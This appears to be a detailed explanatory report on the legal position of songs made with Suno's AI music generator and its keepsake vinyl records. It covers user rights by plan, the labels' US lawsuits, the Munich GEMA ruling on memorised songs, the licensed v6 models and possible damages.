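The birthday song is the simplest to keep or give away. The free user may have to credit Suno on the sleeve, since ConductAtlas' machine-written summary of the current terms still lists that requirement. If a friend copied the song and posted it online, the user would probably have no copyright claim over the music. The user could object to the use of a sleeve photograph they had taken, because the photograph has its own copyright. Another user could get a similar song by chance, since Suno warns that its songs may not be unique, according to Rick's online commentary *Suno's September 2026 Terms of Service* (2026).

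A free user who later wanted to sell copies would be safest subscribing and then making a new song, because subscribing does not give them the right to sell a song they made before. Suno has not said whether free users can order records at all.

A subscriber who wrote the lyrics has much more control. Suno's *What if I have a free plan but wrote my own lyrics?* says that people own the lyrics they write, whichever plan they use. Anyone who copies the whole recording also copies the lyrics, so the subscriber could object even if the music has no copyright. Someone who took only the instrumental backing would be harder to stop. In the US, the subscriber would normally have to register the lyrics before suing. They could not stop Suno from using the song, because the company's terms give it a broad and permanent licence to users' material.

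Customers can sell as many records of a song as they like once they have downloaded it. Suno has announced no shop, so a service such as elasticStage would probably suit them better than Suno Vinyl, if it accepts the song.

No Suno plan allows a customer to sell a remix of another user's song. The new terms limit such remixes to personal and non-commercial use, even if the subscriber has downloaded them. Under a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, both users own any copyright in the remix jointly and equally. Giving the remix as a gift should be allowed, unless the original user included lyrics they had no right to use.

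The word "remix" could confuse people who only edit their own songs. Suno's *How do I make a Remix?* uses it even for cropping a track or changing its speed. Suno's *Can I monetize a Remix?*, written before the new terms, allowed subscribers to sell remixes of their own songs if they made both versions while subscribed. The joint-ownership clause suggests that the new ban is about reworking other people's songs, but Suno has not updated that page to say so.

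A version of a published song is the riskiest kind to put on a record, even as a gift. Making one disc still copies the composition, and a Suno subscription does not license it. A publisher is unlikely to find or pursue someone over a single private record, and in the US that person might argue fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. Suno would face more legal risk, since it would be selling such records to many customers.

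## Lawsuits and licensed models, June 2024 to December 2026

Most of the lawsuits against Suno concern how it trained its models, and none is known to involve Suno Vinyl. But a customer's library may include songs made with models that Suno trained on unlicensed music, and a German court has ruled that Suno, not the user, is responsible when such a model reproduces an existing tune. If a customer ordered a record of such a song, Suno would be selling that tune on a physical product.

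### The record companies' first lawsuit

On 24 June 2024, companies from the three major record groups, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno in Massachusetts and its rival Udio in New York. Akin Gump's *Copyright Allegations Levied Against Music Generators* (2024) notes that these suits were about full recordings, while an earlier case against the AI company Anthropic had focused on song lyrics. The complaint against Suno listed 560 recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI*.

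Suno barely disputed the copying. PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases, reports in *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) that Suno's 2024 answer to the labels' lawsuit described showing its model tens of millions of recordings, presumably including the labels'. Suno's main defence is fair use. It also accused the labels in August 2024 of misusing copyright to protect a monopoly, according to Law360's *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al v. Suno, Inc. et al* (2024).

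US courts weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair use: its purpose, how creative the original is, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. Suno copied whole recordings of creative work for a commercial product, so it needs purpose and market effect to weigh in its favor. On the question of purpose, it says any copying happened out of public view and served to make something new. Loudest's *Suno Urges Court To Block UMG And Sony's Bid* reports that Suno also relies on two June 2025 rulings about Anthropic and Meta, in which judges found that training on books could be transformative, meaning that it put the originals to a new use.

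In September 2025 the labels asked to add a claim that Suno got the recordings by stream-ripping, which means saving music that YouTube offers only for streaming. US law treats bypassing a digital lock as a separate violation, and fair use may not excuse it. Suno has since admitted that it took audio from YouTube with a free program called YT-DLP, but disputes the labels' right to sue over it.

Warner Music Group settled with Suno in November 2025 and left the case in January 2026, while Universal's and Sony's talks with Suno reportedly stalled, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add 61,000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit*. Suno promised Warner new models trained on licensed music. Warner said its artists and songwriters would be able to choose whether their names, voices and compositions appeared in new AI songs.

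### Whether AI songs replace human music

To show market harm, the labels argue that large numbers of cheap AI songs can take listeners and income away from human artists, even if no AI song copies a particular recording. This theory is known as market dilution. The labels cite a report from the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads in July 2026. But uploads are a poor measure of lost income, because many uploaded songs get few plays.

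The two judges in the book cases disagreed about this theory. In the Meta case, Vince Chhabria thought market dilution could often defeat a fair use defence, but found that the authors had presented too little evidence of it. In the Anthropic case, William Alsup rejected the argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well would produce more competing books.

US copyright in a sound recording covers the recorded sounds themselves and does not prevent someone from making a new recording that imitates them. Suno can therefore also argue that competition from new songs is not the kind of harm copyright law prevents. The labels reply that Suno could not have produced those songs without first copying their recordings. The court has not yet decided between these arguments.

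### Analysis: whether keepsake records would help either side

Suno announced its records three weeks before Universal and Sony filed their latest complaint in the first case, on 25 August 2026. UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) begins with a history of recorded music that includes vinyl, but neither side is known to have made an argument about Suno Vinyl. The analysis below considers how each side could use the product in its case.

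The records would slightly help the labels' argument about the purpose of Suno's use, one of the factors in fair use. Suno would be selling finished music in a format the labels also sell, at about the price of a new LP, which would make it harder to describe Suno only as a creative tool. But the labels can already argue that the use is commercial, because Suno charges for subscriptions.

Private keepsakes would slightly help Suno's argument on market harm, because they would probably displace very few of the labels' sales. One-off discs at $45 each also wouldn't flood the market with cheap music. The labels could fairly reply that their main complaint is about streaming, where a few thousand gifts make no difference.

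The labels could also argue that Suno should have paid them for a licence, as it now pays Warner. Both judges in the book cases rejected a similar argument as circular, because a copyright owner can claim a lost fee only if the copier needed permission.

The records probably change little in the lawsuits. Suno has no known record sales to measure, and most fact-gathering in the first case was due to end on 30 September. A shop selling Suno albums to fans would give the labels a better argument, because those albums would compete directly with theirs.

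### Six songs in Munich

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, sued Suno in Munich in January 2025. Its case covered six works: "Forever Young", "Big in Japan", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA kept the number small to make the evidence manageable, according to Complete Music Update's *Songwriter AI victory in Europe as GEMA beats Suno in copyright lawsuit*.

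For each song, GEMA gave Suno the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but no instructions about melody or harmony. GEMA repeated the same prompt until Suno produced a close match, which took 4 attempts for "Mambo No. 5" and 176 for "Atemlos". The dispute was about the songs' music, not their lyrics.

The Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 31 July 2026. The law firm Bird & Bird identified four kinds of infringement in a summary quoted by The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026):

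- Suno copied the songs in the US to train its models.
- It reproduced them in Germany by storing a model that had memorised them.
- It communicated them to the public by offering that model.
- It reproduced and communicated them through the songs the model generated.

The court inferred memorisation from the model's output. Suno accepted that the six songs were in its training data, and the prompts did not supply their tunes. In a summary quoted by Complete Music Update, the court concluded that "coincidence can be excluded" because the matching works are so long and complex. The model does not contain an ordinary audio file of each song, but the judges compared it to an MP3, which is still a copy even though it discards some of the sound.

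Suno argued that its models contain only learned patterns and that GEMA's narrow prompts caused the similarity, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 3* (2026) finds the Munich court's reasoning open to challenge. GEMA did not submit its other attempts as evidence, and the court appointed no independent technical expert. The High Court in London heard technical experts in a case about an image generator and found that the model contained no copies of its training images.

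Even so, Suno's models had very likely memorised something. Lyrics influence a song's rhythm, but they do not determine a long melody, and 176 attempts would not produce a close match by luck. The number of attempts matters more for how often an ordinary user would get such a song. It was also the reason GEMA lost one of its claims. The claim relied on a German right that requires people to be able to get a song at a time of their choosing, and the court found that they could not do so if it might take them 176 tries.

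An EU exception that allows copying for data analysis did not cover Suno. The court held that keeping a song inside a model goes beyond analysis, and that Suno had no lawful access to the recordings because it bypassed YouTube's protection.

The judges also applied US law to the training and found that all four fair use factors counted against Suno, though their ruling does not bind US courts. They said the Anthropic and Meta cases differed because nobody there had shown the models producing close copies. Their reasoning on market harm is weaker. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that they considered harm evident even if only one prompt in 176 produced a close copy, since Suno had 2.21 million visitors in one month. But GEMA's prompts contained the full lyrics of famous songs, which most visitors would not enter. The judges also cited YouTube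 tutorials on making covers of well-known songs with Suno, which show that some users try this but not how many.

The court ordered Suno to stop using the six works for training, storing them in its models, offering those models in Germany and distributing arrangements of the works. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000. Suno must also disclose its revenue from the infringements since July 2023 and pay damages, but only for three of the works and the chorus of a fourth. The court has not yet set the damages.

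The judgment was not final when the court issued it. Suno said it was considering an appeal, according to Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026), and The Freelance wrote on 7 September that the deadline to appeal had not passed. Searches found no report of an appeal. Until the judgment is final, GEMA can enforce each ban only if it puts up €150,000 as security.

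### What the ruling could mean for a disc

Suppose a customer in Hamburg gave Suno the lyrics of "Forever Young", got back something close to the original tune, and now orders it on a record. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) explains that, under the Munich court's reasoning, a recognisable adaptation also counts as a reproduction once it exists in material form. The record is clearly a material form, and because the copy would be on it, GEMA would not have to prove that the model had memorised the song.

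Germany's exception for private copying would be very unlikely to cover Suno. It lets people make single copies for themselves, or have someone else make them for free, but Suno would charge about $45. If the ban on distributing arrangements were in force, shipping this record to Germany could also lead to a fine, so the customer might never receive it.

Suno could check songs before making the records, but this would be difficult. Software that recognises recordings may miss a new performance of the same tune, so Suno would also need to compare melodies. It could also look for famous lyrics. A birthday song with original lyrics is much less likely to match an existing song, since GEMA got its matches by entering the lyrics of existing hits.

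The Munich case concerned v3.5 and v4, two models that Suno has since retired but whose songs remain in users' libraries.

### The licensed models

Suno launched v6 on 9 September 2026. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, said the company had trained v6 from scratch on different data from that used for its earlier models, with none from Universal or Sony, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). The training data combined licensed music with user data, which Suno says consists of signals about which of a song's two versions users prefer, not recordings they uploaded.

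Accounts differ on which licensed music Suno had used to train v6 by its launch. Brody told Axios that Suno had trained it on Warner music, and the companies said they were adding music from BMG and participating artists at Believe. MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music* lists BMG's recordings as part of the original training data. Nobody outside the companies has published a check of the data.

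The partners will share revenue from Suno, but they have not disclosed the terms. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff that its artists and songwriters would share in revenue from Suno's paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). However, The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* reports that labels were paid from launch day, while artists must wait for a product that does not exist yet. Suno has not said whether its partners will receive any money from record sales.

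Licensed training addresses part of the ethical objection to Suno's records, but only for songs made with v6. A customer could put a v4 song from 2025 and a v6 song on the same side of a record. Suno could label each track with the model that made it, or accept only v6 songs for records, but it has announced neither.

### The second lawsuit

During the first case, Universal and Sony got access to Suno's training data and searched it with Audible Magic, a service that recognises recordings by their sound. In May 2026 they asked to add 61,026 recordings to their original 560, and called the new total "only a small fraction" of the matches. Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused in August and suggested a separate lawsuit. On 18 September the labels filed one over 60,202 recordings.

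Sony Music and UMG also challenged v6, claiming that Suno had found a roundabout way to train it on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). The preference data may be one such route, because users were comparing songs from models that had learned from the labels' recordings. Suno told Axios that v6 incorporated technical and preference lessons from its earlier models. It is much harder to determine whether that amounts to copying the original recordings than whether Suno copied them in the first place.

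Suno answered the labels' second suit on 20 October. It again admitted using audio from YouTube, denied that this was unlawful, and raised fair use and copyright misuse as defences, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026). On 30 October it asked Saylor to pause the case until he had ruled on fair use in the first. Saylor had already said in August that he could pause a parallel case, so the request has a reasonable chance. Searches found no ruling on the request by early December.

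A decision on fair use is still some way off. The deadline for asking the judge to decide the first case without a trial is 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). A settlement could affect customers sooner. Udio stopped all downloads after settling with Universal. If Suno accepted similar terms, it might have to drop the records or negotiate an exception for them.

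### How much the labels could win

US law lets copyright owners choose statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of the actual loss. The usual range is $750 to $30,000 for each work, and the maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. At that maximum, the second lawsuit would be worth

60,202 × $150,000 ≈ $9.03 billion,

well above Suno's $5.4 billion valuation. The table shows how much the result depends on the amount per work. It includes two outcomes from other cases. In 2009 a jury in the same federal court awarded $22,500 a song against Joel Tenenbaum, a student who had shared music online, and Anthropic settled with book authors and publishers for about $3,000 a book.

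| Basis | Amount per work | 560 recordings | 60,202 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual minimum | $750 | $420,000 | $45 million |
| Anthropic settlement | $3,000 | $1.7 million | $181 million |
| Tenenbaum verdict | $22,500 | $12.6 million | $1.35 billion |
| Usual maximum | $30,000 | $16.8 million | $1.81 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $84 million | $9.03 billion |

The $9.03 billion figure is a theoretical ceiling. The labels would have to defeat the fair use defence, prove wilful infringement and persuade the court to award the maximum for every recording. They would also need valid ownership and, for most recordings, registration before the copying began. Suno disputes the registrations and says it does not know who owns the recordings.

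The law allows one award per work, however many times Suno copied it. It also treats a compilation as one work, so Suno could argue that songs from the same album should count as one. The labels could reply that each song counts separately because it has its own economic value, a test that the federal appeals court covering Massachusetts has used.

The YouTube claim carries separate damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of bypassing a digital lock. If every recording in the second case counted as one act, the maximum would be about $151 million. Customers would owe none of this money, but a very large award could leave Suno unable to deliver records they had paid for.

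### Other claims against Suno

Koda, which represents Danish songwriters and publishers, sued Suno in Copenhagen in November 2025. If Koda wins, Suno's licensing problem could extend beyond Germany.

The music publisher Round Hill sued Suno and the data-collection company Bright Data on 17 August 2026. Round Hill says that damages could be $1 billion or more and that it does not intend to settle.

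In September four musicians, among them the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell, brought a proposed class action that accuses Suno of exploiting their names and likenesses without consent. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the case now has 20 named plaintiffs and covers v6, which the plaintiffs say still accepts artists' names as prompts. Suno says its current models turn those names into general musical descriptions. On 25 November the judge denied Suno's request to dismiss the case because the plaintiffs had filed a new complaint, so she has not yet decided whether their claims are valid.
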